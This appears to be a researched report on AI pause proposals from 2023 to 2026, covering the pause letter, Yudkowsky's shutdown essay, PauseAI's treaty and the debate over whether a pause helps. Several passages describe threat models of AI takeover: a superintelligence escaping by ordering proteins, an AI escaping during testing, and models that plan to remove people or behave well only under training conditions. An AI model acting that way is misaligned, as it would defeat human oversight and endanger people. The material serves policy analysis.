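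### Who signed, and why

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. Some early names were false because somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready and pranksters added names. The institute later changed how it checked signatures. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign.

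For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories from their own university. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people, and others filled in a questionnaire.

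Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Most did not expect the apocalypse they thought parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and said people should deal with the dangers already present. Others wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act, or get the public to pay attention. All of them thought the companies were developing AI too fast and with too little testing. They worried about AI-written falsehoods, fraud, unemployment, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few large firms.

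A minority did fear what the takeover argument describes. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, noted that software engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it. With AI, he thought, there was a possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right", which is the no-recovery premise. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. His argument depends on the premises of reach and no recovery, but not on takeover being likely.

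People who played down the risk of an AI apocalypse could still support severe rules. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and one anonymous respondent raised, with varying confidence, the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

The study was a university course paper without peer review, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. Signatories from MIT had an extra chance of being selected. The students also reported over 50,000 signatures, which conflicts with the institute's own count. The early signatories may differ from the tens of thousands who came later, and 37 answers cannot show what share of the later signatories expected a takeover. Still, the study shows that some prominent people signed without expecting one. The list of signatures is therefore good evidence of alarm about the pace of AI, but not of how many experts believed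 in a sudden takeover.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of very large language models. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected three days after the letter appeared, in a statement that the DAIR Institute (2023), Gebru's research organisation, published on 31 March. They wrote that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the actions of people and companies. They wanted regulation that would hold companies accountable, make them disclose more about their systems and stop them from exploiting workers.

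The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including the one on marking AI-generated content. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" directed people's attention to imaginary machines. They also called the institute longtermist, meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and said that such a group's vision of that future should not guide policy. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected more narrowly in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

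The institute replied that concern about present harms was compatible with concern about future ones, and that it had supported laws against present harms. Its seven recommendations partly support this reply, since auditing, liability and content standards would all help with the harms that Gebru and her colleagues had in mind. The two sides disagree about the pause itself. Stopping the training of new systems would not help a worker whom an existing system has treated unfairly, and rules on transparency and labour would not stop a lab from training a dangerous system if it disclosed enough and paid its staff properly. Whether to prohibit training therefore depends on whether the next systems could be far more dangerous than current ones. Gebru and her colleagues dismissed that possibility without refuting it, and the letter asserted it with little argument.

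### What happened next

No lab announced the pause the letter had asked for, and no government imposed one. By 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and thought competition had intensified. When the six months ran out, it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), which lists some political results. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, complained that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws, and that no major company was willing to disclose its training data.

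It is hard to judge how much of the political activity the letter caused. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users by January and GPT-4 had just come out, so politicians had other reasons to take an interest. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who took part in the student survey, believed the companies had slowed down somewhat but admitted nobody could know.

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to let people voice their worries without being called Luddites, and he considered the letter an overwhelming success by that standard. Hindsight may have influenced this account, but it agrees with what the surveyed signatories had said in the spring, before the outcome was clear.

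The institute had already said that the main reason the labs would not stop by themselves was competitive pressure to keep training larger models. It believed that they would like a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told the students that no company trusted the others to stop as well. The letter's conditions address this, since a pause that is verifiable and includes all the key actors leaves nobody at a disadvantage. But no organisation existed that could verify it, and the letter does not say who should convene the companies or which government should act if they failed. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that, according to experts, no company could yet credibly slow down on its own, because it would still risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

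Tegmark was more hopeful about governments. He thought people exaggerated the rivalry between the United States and China, because the Chinese Communist Party would be terrified that a Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. Each government would therefore have a selfish reason to restrain its own companies, and the governments could negotiate afterwards. Like Grace's argument about arms races, this argument works only if the governments believe they could not control a superintelligence.

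By October, Tegmark wanted stricter limits than those in the letter. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written statement for a forum of US senators, Tegmark (2023) divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable ones, which he identified with superintelligence. He supported the first two. For the third, he wanted the government to refuse developers a licence, with no set end date, at least until people could be "absolutely certain" that they had adequate safeguards.

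## Yudkowsky's shutdown essay and the founding of PauseAI, 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky had been demanding limits with no end date for almost seven months when Tegmark asked the senators for them. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay that TIME published on 29 March 2023, he explained why he had not signed the pause letter. He thought that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the letter understated the danger. He recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that the magazine had given him one day to write the essay.

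AI research had taken more than 60 years to produce systems like GPT-4, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. Thirty years is 60 times the length of the pause in the letter. The figure is a rough guess based on the history of a different problem, but it explains why he saw no use in a pause of fixed length.

### What the essay demanded

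Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters used to train the most powerful systems and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computation anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years as methods improved. He might have allowed an exemption for systems that only solve problems in biology, learn nothing from internet text and never reach the point of talking or planning, but he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

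| Demand | Premises behind it | Yudkowsky's reason |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | Misalignment, no recovery | Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and a failed first attempt leaves nobody to try again |
| Stopping large runs now | Reach, unknown threshold | A lab could cross a critical line without noticing |
| A ceiling that falls | Reach, unknown threshold | Better methods get more out of the same computation |
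| No exemption for governments or militaries | Misalignment, any developer | The technology "can have no true owner" |
| Tracking GPUs, with immediate international agreements | Any developer | Forbidden work would otherwise move abroad |
| Force against a country that builds anyway | Any developer, no recovery | One such datacentre could kill everyone on Earth |

The essay also includes the speed premise, but it does not mention recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks at millions of times human speed and starts out confined to computers. It could escape by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. His argument would therefore still apply if an intelligence explosion were impossible, provided developers could reach that level of capability some other way.

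Yudkowsky offered much less support for the claim that AI would become far more capable than humans. The essay compares humanity facing such an AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, or the 11th century fighting the 21st. These comparisons show what a large gap in ability would mean, but they give no reason to think that bigger versions of GPT-4 would create one.

### Why the airstrike clause needs two premises

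Yudkowsky's most controversial demand was that, if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

The case for attacking another country's datacentre before it does harm depends on two premises. The first, the any-developer premise, is that a dangerous AI would threaten every country no matter who built it. If it threatened only the country that built it, other countries could leave that country alone. The second is that people could not recover from a failure, because otherwise other governments could wait until the datacentre did some harm and then respond with that evidence.

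A rough calculation shows how much depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the datacentre would kill everyone, *q* the chance that a strike would start a nuclear war, and *f* the share of humanity that the war would kill. If the strike removes the danger, and only people now alive count, it saves lives on average when

q × f < p.

If *q* is 10% and *f* is one half, *p* must exceed 5%. Yudkowsky thought extinction was the obvious result of building such a system, so for him this condition is easily met. Concern for future generations lowers the threshold further, since a nuclear war, unlike extinction, would leave survivors who could rebuild. If outsiders could not build a dangerous system, *p* would be close to zero and the argument would fail.

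A commenter in a thread of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of doom at below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane". At a 20% risk, a strike would pass the test above, but that figure covers AI as a whole, and a single datacentre might add far less. At the 2% per system used in the earlier example, the strike would fail. The commenter was also thinking of repeated attacks on China, which would raise both *q* and *f*, whereas Yudkowsky wanted China to join the agreement.

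The strike would achieve little if other countries were free to build the same system a year later. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky describes force as a way to protect a ban that is already working.

The clause also answers his 2022 objection that any agreement to hold back would only delay the builders who ignored it. On 31 March he wrote that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would be impossible. He thought a coalition willing to use force could succeed without Russia, for instance, and he considered such a plan extraordinary but not impossible. He still did not expect governments to try it.

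### The charge that he was calling for violence

Critics accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, and some said that he wanted nuclear strikes. He replied in two notes included in the LessWrong copy of his TIME essay. In the note of 30 March, he argued that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that a treaty may likewise need sanctions or war to enforce it. He cited George Orwell's complaint that governments hide brutal policies behind vague words, and said he had been explicit about the force his proposal might require so that opponents could argue that it wasn't worth it. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and thought that ordinary people mean the unlawful kind when they say "violence".

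The next day he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, but he would accept the risk that the other country might retaliate with them after a conventional strike. He also thought a coalition should announce its intentions well in advance, since wars have started because one side misjudged what the other would fight over.

Yudkowsky's appeal to law is weak against countries that have not signed the treaty. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories, and offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. Another commenter on the forum replied that the strike was unlawful, and that he knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory that has not attacked first. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force against any country, but Russia and China can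 each veto a resolution. In both the Osirak strike and its 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, Israel was a nuclear power attacking a country without nuclear weapons, so the strikes provide little evidence of how a nuclear state would react.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he relied less on legality and more on predictability. He argued that acceptable force comes from a short list of known sources, and that people can avoid it by following rules they can learn. A coalition that clearly announced its limits could meet this standard even if lawyers disagreed about whether a strike was legal. Shapira, a podcaster who shares Yudkowsky's fears, similarly argued that a strict treaty involves force only if somebody decides to break it.

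Yudkowsky also argued that attacks by individuals could not work, because if someone removed one executive or ruined one company, others would hire the researchers and buy the chips. He said that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He therefore sees much less value in partial measures than Grace did when she argued that slowing down comes in degrees. Their views would be compatible if the delay gave alignment research enough time to make progress, which he doubts.

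Yudkowsky has applied the same reasoning to lawful but local measures. When the people behind a proposed national ban on new datacentres asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations, though he claims only that his words may have influenced them. His organisation's position also hardened. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of his book with Soares, treats a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory as about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

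### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that addressed none of these questions. Its signatories declared that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, as the Berliner Zeitung noted in 2026.

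The premise test cannot be applied here because the sentence does not forbid or require anything specific. It also does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so it covers a sudden takeover, a slow one, or a disease that a terrorist engineered with AI's help. The two comparisons do not imply a ban either, since governments respond to pandemics with surveillance and vaccines, and to nuclear weapons with deterrence and arms control. A signatory could want more safety research, a licensing law or a worldwide halt.

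The three executives kept training larger models, so their signatures are evidence that they took the risk seriously but not that they favoured stopping. Yudkowsky thinks most of the signatories came to the issue late and have not grasped all the reasons to worry, but that what they endorsed is enough to justify action.

### PauseAI and its proposal

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur who ran a software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht the same month. He had become worried about human extinction after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he put his job on hold to organise a protest movement. PauseAI held its first demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

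PauseAI first aimed to persuade one government to hold a summit where countries could agree on a treaty. Its *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* notes that the British government announced a summit five weeks after the first protest. The timing is weak evidence of PauseAI's influence, since the pause letter and ChatGPT had already put AI on the political agenda.

On its proposal page, PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In the version of 9 October 2024, the agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters (weights). This threshold is low, since the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. The agency would also have to approve each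 deployment after independent testing.

A stricter rule would apply to general systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers could train one only if its safety could be guaranteed. PauseAI counts a system as more powerful if it meets any one of three criteria:

- It has more than 10^12 parameters.
- Its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP.
- Its capabilities are likely to exceed GPT-4's.

The capability criterion would cover systems that better methods had made more capable without extra computation, a problem that Yudkowsky's falling ceiling also addresses. But like the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", it would be harder to enforce than a limit on computation.

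In 2023, PauseAI's proposed limit on training was set at the level of the most capable models. Many models have passed it since, and PauseAI does not ask for existing models to be withdrawn. By late 2026, the same wording would therefore leave on sale models stronger than any new one a developer could train without a guarantee.

Developers could resume only with both guaranteed safety and democratic control. PauseAI adds that alignment may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. The pause could therefore become a permanent ban. For the longer term, the group suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware, because it expects that training a superintelligence may one day cost only a few thousand dollars.

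PauseAI now wants a fast treaty process that includes the United States and China and that no single country can veto. According to passages quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues such proposals, a large enough coalition could block the deployment of a superhuman system once the treaty was in force, even if the system were safe. The coalition could also object to the values or instructions that the developers had given the system.

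### Which demands survive without a sudden takeover

The proposal page names several dangers:

- Nobody may be able to control a very capable AI.
- A newly published method could make AI far more capable overnight.
- Training a superintelligence could become cheap enough for almost anyone.
- One company or country could control a superintelligence.
- People could commit crimes with AI systems.
- AI could widen inequality.

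Testing before release, holding developers liable for crimes, and PauseAI's proposed ban on training on copyrighted works don't depend on any of the six premises, and would make sense even if no AI could ever take over. PauseAI expects the ban to reduce inequality as well as slow progress.

The demand for democratic control also still applies if the misalignment premise is false, and becomes more important, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owner could give that owner enormous power. The demand still needs at least a weaker form of the reach premise, since control of the system would matter little if it could not overpower anyone.

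The ban on training beyond GPT-4 is harder to justify. If a bad system could be detected and switched off, regulators could let developers train it and refuse permission to release it. Regulators need a safety guarantee before training only if training might produce a system that escapes, or if they cannot prevent the theft of a finished model. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might still want the ban, but could accept one that started later and ended earlier.

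Limits on research and hardware respond to the possibility that any small developer could build an AI capable of takeover, and misuse is a separate reason for them. If a cheap home computer could run an AI that designs biological weapons, one malicious user would be enough to cause a disaster. But this argument supports controls on particular dangerous abilities more readily than a general limit on better chips.

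### The two proposals compared

| | Yudkowsky's essay | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Indefinite, with safety work likely to need 30 years or more | Until safety and democratic control are assured, possibly for ever |
| Scope | All large training runs and GPU clusters, with a possible exemption for biology | General systems above GPT-4, with approval for much smaller runs; narrow systems exempt |
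| Countries | Everyone, including non-signatories | All UN members, with individual countries starting now |
| Enforcement | GPU tracking, and airstrikes as a last resort | GPU tracking, inspections, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers |
| Condition for lifting | None stated | A guarantee of safety, plus democratic control |

Both proposals accept the premise that any developer could cause the catastrophe, but only Yudkowsky's essay includes a plan for a country that refuses to join. PauseAI notes that a few companies control the supply of AI chips, which gives a treaty's members leverage over outsiders. That leverage would shrink if training became as cheap as the group expects, so it also wants to slow progress in hardware and training methods.

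Yudkowsky wrote in his essay that safety would require new scientific insights, but he did not say who would judge when developers had found them. PauseAI assigns this job to an agency, though nobody knows how to give the guarantee that the agency would demand.

### Protests, chapters and appeals

PauseAI demonstrated outside the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there signed a declaration acknowledging potentially catastrophic risks. Meindertsma considered the declaration a small first step, short of a binding treaty. In February 2024, members gathered outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, partly because the company had relaxed its rules on military use. That May, before the next summit in Seoul, the movement held protests in 13 countries.

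PauseAI Germany, one of the movement's national chapters, had 101 members on 19 January 2026, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *PauseAI Germany*, 2026). Six people lobby for the chapter, which reported no spending on lobbying in 2025, no paid lobbyists and no income from donations or membership fees.

The chapter demands a ban under international law on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only once there was broad scientific consensus that development was safe, and strong public approval. The chapter still wants an agency like the IAEA, technical thresholds and independent safety tests. The conditions for lifting the ban are easier to judge than a guarantee of safety, since scientists can reach a consensus without certainty, and they are arguably milder than those for a pause, even though "ban" is the harsher word.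 The PauseAI chapter's home page, *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* ("We can still prevent the loss of control over AI"), shows the extinction statement below a demand for a treaty and recommends MIRI's draft as one possible text.

For the summit that India hosted from 16 to 20 February 2026, PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* asked supporters to sign a petition and email the officials responsible for their country's AI policy. The petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, had versions for 13 countries. It had 1,000 signatures by 12 February, according to *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026), and 3,889 when counted in May. The pause letter had gained more than 27,000 signatures in its first six weeks.

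The group has had more success recruiting academics. The Berliner Zeitung reported that more than 150 German professors backed its appeal for the 2026 AI summit. They called for "red lines" and binding safety standards, which are much weaker demands than a halt. A professor who rejected all six premises could still sign such an appeal out of concern about autonomous weapons or mass manipulation. The appeal therefore shows that PauseAI can win respectable allies for regulation, but not how many of them would support its treaty.

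## The dispute over whether a pause would reduce the danger, 2023 to 2026

PauseAI and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to stop AI, but both assumed that stopping would make people safer. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a week of debate on whether that was true. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that it wasn't, because a pause would keep safety researchers away from the best models, allow a sudden jump in ability when it ended, and push research underground or into countries with looser rules. She later added that even a worldwide pause, which she thought unlikely, would do more harm than good, because enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny.

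Belrose agreed with Yudkowsky that almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from a fast takeoff, in which people might get only one chance to get alignment right. But she expected slow progress by default, because each extra unit of computing power improves a model less than the one before, and she feared that a pause would make progress fast. She also asked readers to judge the pause that governments would probably adopt, not the one advocates would choose. Most replies to her describe a better pause than the one she expected from governments.

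### Overhang

An overhang builds up because a pause on large training runs doesn't stop most of what makes them possible. Chip makers keep improving their chips, companies keep buying them to run existing models, and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once.

Suppose that the computation in the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. If everything except the training itself continued as before, a pause of *t* years would allow a jump of 5^*t* when it ended:

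- After six months, the jump would be 5^0.5 ≈ 2.2 times.
- After three years, it would be 5^3 = 125 times.

Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, argued that gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in fairly simple AIs, and that a pause of this kind replaces it with sudden progress. After a three-year pause, developers could go straight to systems trained with 125 times the original computation and pass a dangerous threshold without ever having seen a system just below it. Without the pause, training runs would have reached the same size by the same date, but developers would have built systems with 5 and 25 times the original computation on the way, and might have noticed trouble in one of them. The six-month pause in the 2023 letter would hardly have raised the problem, since a jump of 2.2 times is less than one ordinary year's growth.

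Better methods would make the jump larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that they bring a threefold saving each year, and at that rate three years of research would multiply the jump by another 27.

The figure of 125 is near the top of the plausible range for computation, though, because companies would have to keep expanding their data centres at the old rate while the law forbade them to train anything larger. Belrose's own calculation used only the price of computing, which she expected to keep halving every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. That gives a factor of 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty, but only about 2.3 after three. The jump after a three-year pause would fall between 2.3 and 125, depending on how much companies still invested, and demand for running existing models might keep them investing heavily.

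One reply is that governments could also halt chip production. Chips would then stop accumulating, and developers could add computing power to training only by moving existing chips from other work. Belrose noted that neither the pause letter nor PauseAI had asked for this, and she thought it would be much harder politically because the same chips go into games consoles, scientific computers and many other products. PauseAI has since suggested limits on hardware progress.

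Another reply is that a regulator could lift the pause in stages. Belrose granted that this would help, but pointed out that developers would still gain access to computation faster than they would have without the pause. That is true if the regulator wants to catch up with the old trend. After a three-year pause, a limit on computation that rose tenfold a year would take about seven years to catch up with a trend that rose fivefold, since the gap would halve each year. A limit that rose only fivefold a year would never catch up, and progress would be no faster than before, but three years behind. A slow release would still leave a large stock of idle chips available to anyone who broke the rules or persuaded a government to drop them. Belrose expected political pressure to drop the rules once other countries began to catch up.

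*We're Not Ready*, an essay on the same forum, offers a different defence. It favours some bans even if they would do nothing about hardware or better methods, because they would send other countries a strong signal about how serious the threat is, though it expresses "very low confidence" in this judgment.

The overhang objection concerns the speed premise. Belrose thinks fast takeoff is avoidable and that a pause might cause one. Someone who accepts all six premises already expects a jump, so for them the objection counts mainly against a short pause with a fixed end. It also gives them a reason to include chips and research in the halt. Even under a permanent ban, idle chips would make every violation more dangerous.

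### Safety research without frontier models

Belrose compared alignment to other engineering, in which people try something, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She expected research to stagnate during a pause, citing the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and worked on theory and toy experiments. She thought little of this work had helped, and noted that MIRI itself had admitted failure.

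This history is a weak guide to a pause, because researchers would still have every model that already existed. The objection also weakens as models improve. According to Anthropic (2026), language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, but by February 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks on their own. A pause that began in 2026 would leave researchers with far better models to study than GPT-4.

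Belrose also argued that AI is easier to align than people or animals because developers can read and change every weight. The training procedure, gradient descent, takes account of everything in the network and favours simple solutions that work. A secret plan to kill people would add complexity without improving the model's results, so training would tend to remove it.

One commenter answered that planning and gathering knowledge do improve results, and that a good enough planner might work out for itself that removing people would help it. Researchers also couldn't reliably tell a model that would behave well everywhere from one that behaved well only in conditions like its training. Belrose agreed that the question was whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, but she thought language models were strong evidence that it does.

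If she is right about this, the misalignment premise is much weaker. Someone who holds all six premises would be less troubled by the loss of frontier models, because they doubt that experiments on a weak system reveal much about one that can take over, and they are afraid to build the system that would teach them most. But they still need a solution before anyone lifts the halt, so if research is slower without new models, the halt has to last longer.

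### Countries and companies that do not stop

Alexander described the risk of a pause for a country that cares who builds powerful AI first. If the United States paused and China did not, China would catch up while the United States made no progress. A badly enforced pause would also hold back the most careful companies, much as Kurzweil had warned in 2005.

Belrose also argued that illegal labs inside the pausing countries could train models on rented computers abroad, and that the researchers least concerned about safety could join foreign companies without leaving home. She expected governments outside the pause to see an opportunity and invest more. Their progress would set a deadline for lifting the pause, which would make a gradual release less likely and the overhang more dangerous. She doubted that the ban on chemical weapons was a useful precedent, because AGI would be far more valuable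 to an army and to an economy than poison gas.

In the comments on Belrose's essay, a defender of a national pause called it a stop-gap until stronger international regulation was ready. Belrose replied that nobody could assume a national pause would lead to a global one, and asked whether a national pause that failed to do so would be worse than no pause. Her question is fair, but advocates can accept some risk of failure if the signal a national pause sends to other countries makes an international agreement likely enough. Neither side had a good way to estimate that likelihood.

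The damage also depends on how far ahead the pausing developer is. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He thought it relatively attractive but limited, because it was unclear who was ahead and any lead was only a few months. He also warned that if a government pauses civilian work but exempts its military, development may move to a place with less openness and more interest in weapons.

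This objection does not challenge any of the six premises. It uses the any-developer premise to show that a partial pause fails, so anyone who accepts that premise should take the objection very seriously and call for a halt everywhere. They then have to explain how inspectors would verify the halt, which MIRI attempts in its 2025 treaty drafts.

### The power to enforce a halt

A worldwide halt would need a body strong enough to impose it on unwilling states. Belrose thought this could lead to a permanent global tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. Bostrom worried that a tightly enforced ban would be hard to end, since no country would be left where AI could develop. He described how postponement might continue indefinitely without anyone choosing a permanent ban. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they always have a reason to wait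 a few more decades, and by then others with the same reason have replaced them.

How much power an enforcer needs depends on what it has to watch. As long as frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can focus on a limited number of large sites. If better methods made dangerous training possible on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch almost everyone. The research limits that Scher and colleagues want would help prevent this, but they are also intrusive.

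Building superintelligence could also concentrate power. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader warned that alignment might narrowly fail, producing an AI that obeyed a few powerful people, who could then dominate everyone else forever. This outcome seemed more likely to the reader by the day. The argument is strongest against critics who expect alignment to succeed, since an AI that obeys nobody gives its makers no power.

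The tyranny objection raises a further risk without disputing any of the six premises. How much that risk matters depends on how likely a takeover is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% may accept a considerable risk of tyranny to avoid it, especially if the tyranny might one day fall, but might well refuse if they put the chance at 5%. Even people who accept all six premises have a reason to prefer the least powerful enforcer that would work.

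### The cost of delayed benefits

Bostrom's paper is mainly about what people now alive would lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

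(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk falls to

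(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should go ahead when the risk has fallen to about 19%. The best waits from different starting levels of risk are as follows.

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
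| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits are best only if the risk is high and safety research makes slow progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is no progress, waiting is pointless.

The results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future of their own lives. Bostrom tries a 3% yearly discount, under which a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. With that discount, the 97% limit in the simple choice falls to about 44%. At an initial risk of 50%, the best wait becomes 29 years if safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, and people should never launch if safety work makes no progress. He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, which shortens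 the waits again.

The best time to launch also depends on the assumed death rate. Bostrom's constant rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With the lower rate and a 10% yearly cut in risk, the launch should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so for a long wait the threshold would be between those two figures. Bostrom's constant rate overstates how many people would die during a short pause.

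In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months if today's risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also choose how soon to reach AGI and today's risk is 20%, the best course would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which here means reaching AGI immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years.

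This advice is nearly the opposite of halting at today's frontier. It works only if the danger begins at deployment and researchers can keep an AGI confined while they study it. Someone who accepts the premises of reach, misalignment and unknown threshold would say that the system might escape during testing, or that nobody would know it was dangerous until it escaped.

Many readers objected instead to Bostrom's moral assumption, which counts only the interests of people now alive, mostly the length and quality of their lives. A critic on LessWrong said that this choice settled the answer in advance, and that living people also care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the assumption as the whole truth and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, found arguing for acceleration in the present circumstances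 abhorrent. If future generations count fully, the answer can change completely. Bostrom's own 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also says the 2026 paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

The objection can hold even if a takeover is likely. MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90%, could accept most of the arithmetic and still want a halt, because they value humanity's future or think safety work needs decades. But if the halt lasted decades, many people now alive would die before anyone could benefit from superintelligence, and advocates who expect alignment to succeed eventually have to accept those deaths.

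### Stopping only when tests show a danger

A conditional pause would avoid much of the harm of delay, because developers would stop only if tests found a danger they could not handle. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) defended this approach. Evan Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its *responsible scaling policy* (RSP), a document in which a developer says what level of AI ability it can handle safely and when it would stop. He thought people who wanted a pause should name the condition for ending it and press companies to adopt it. He argued that people with no such condition wanted a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for the time being.

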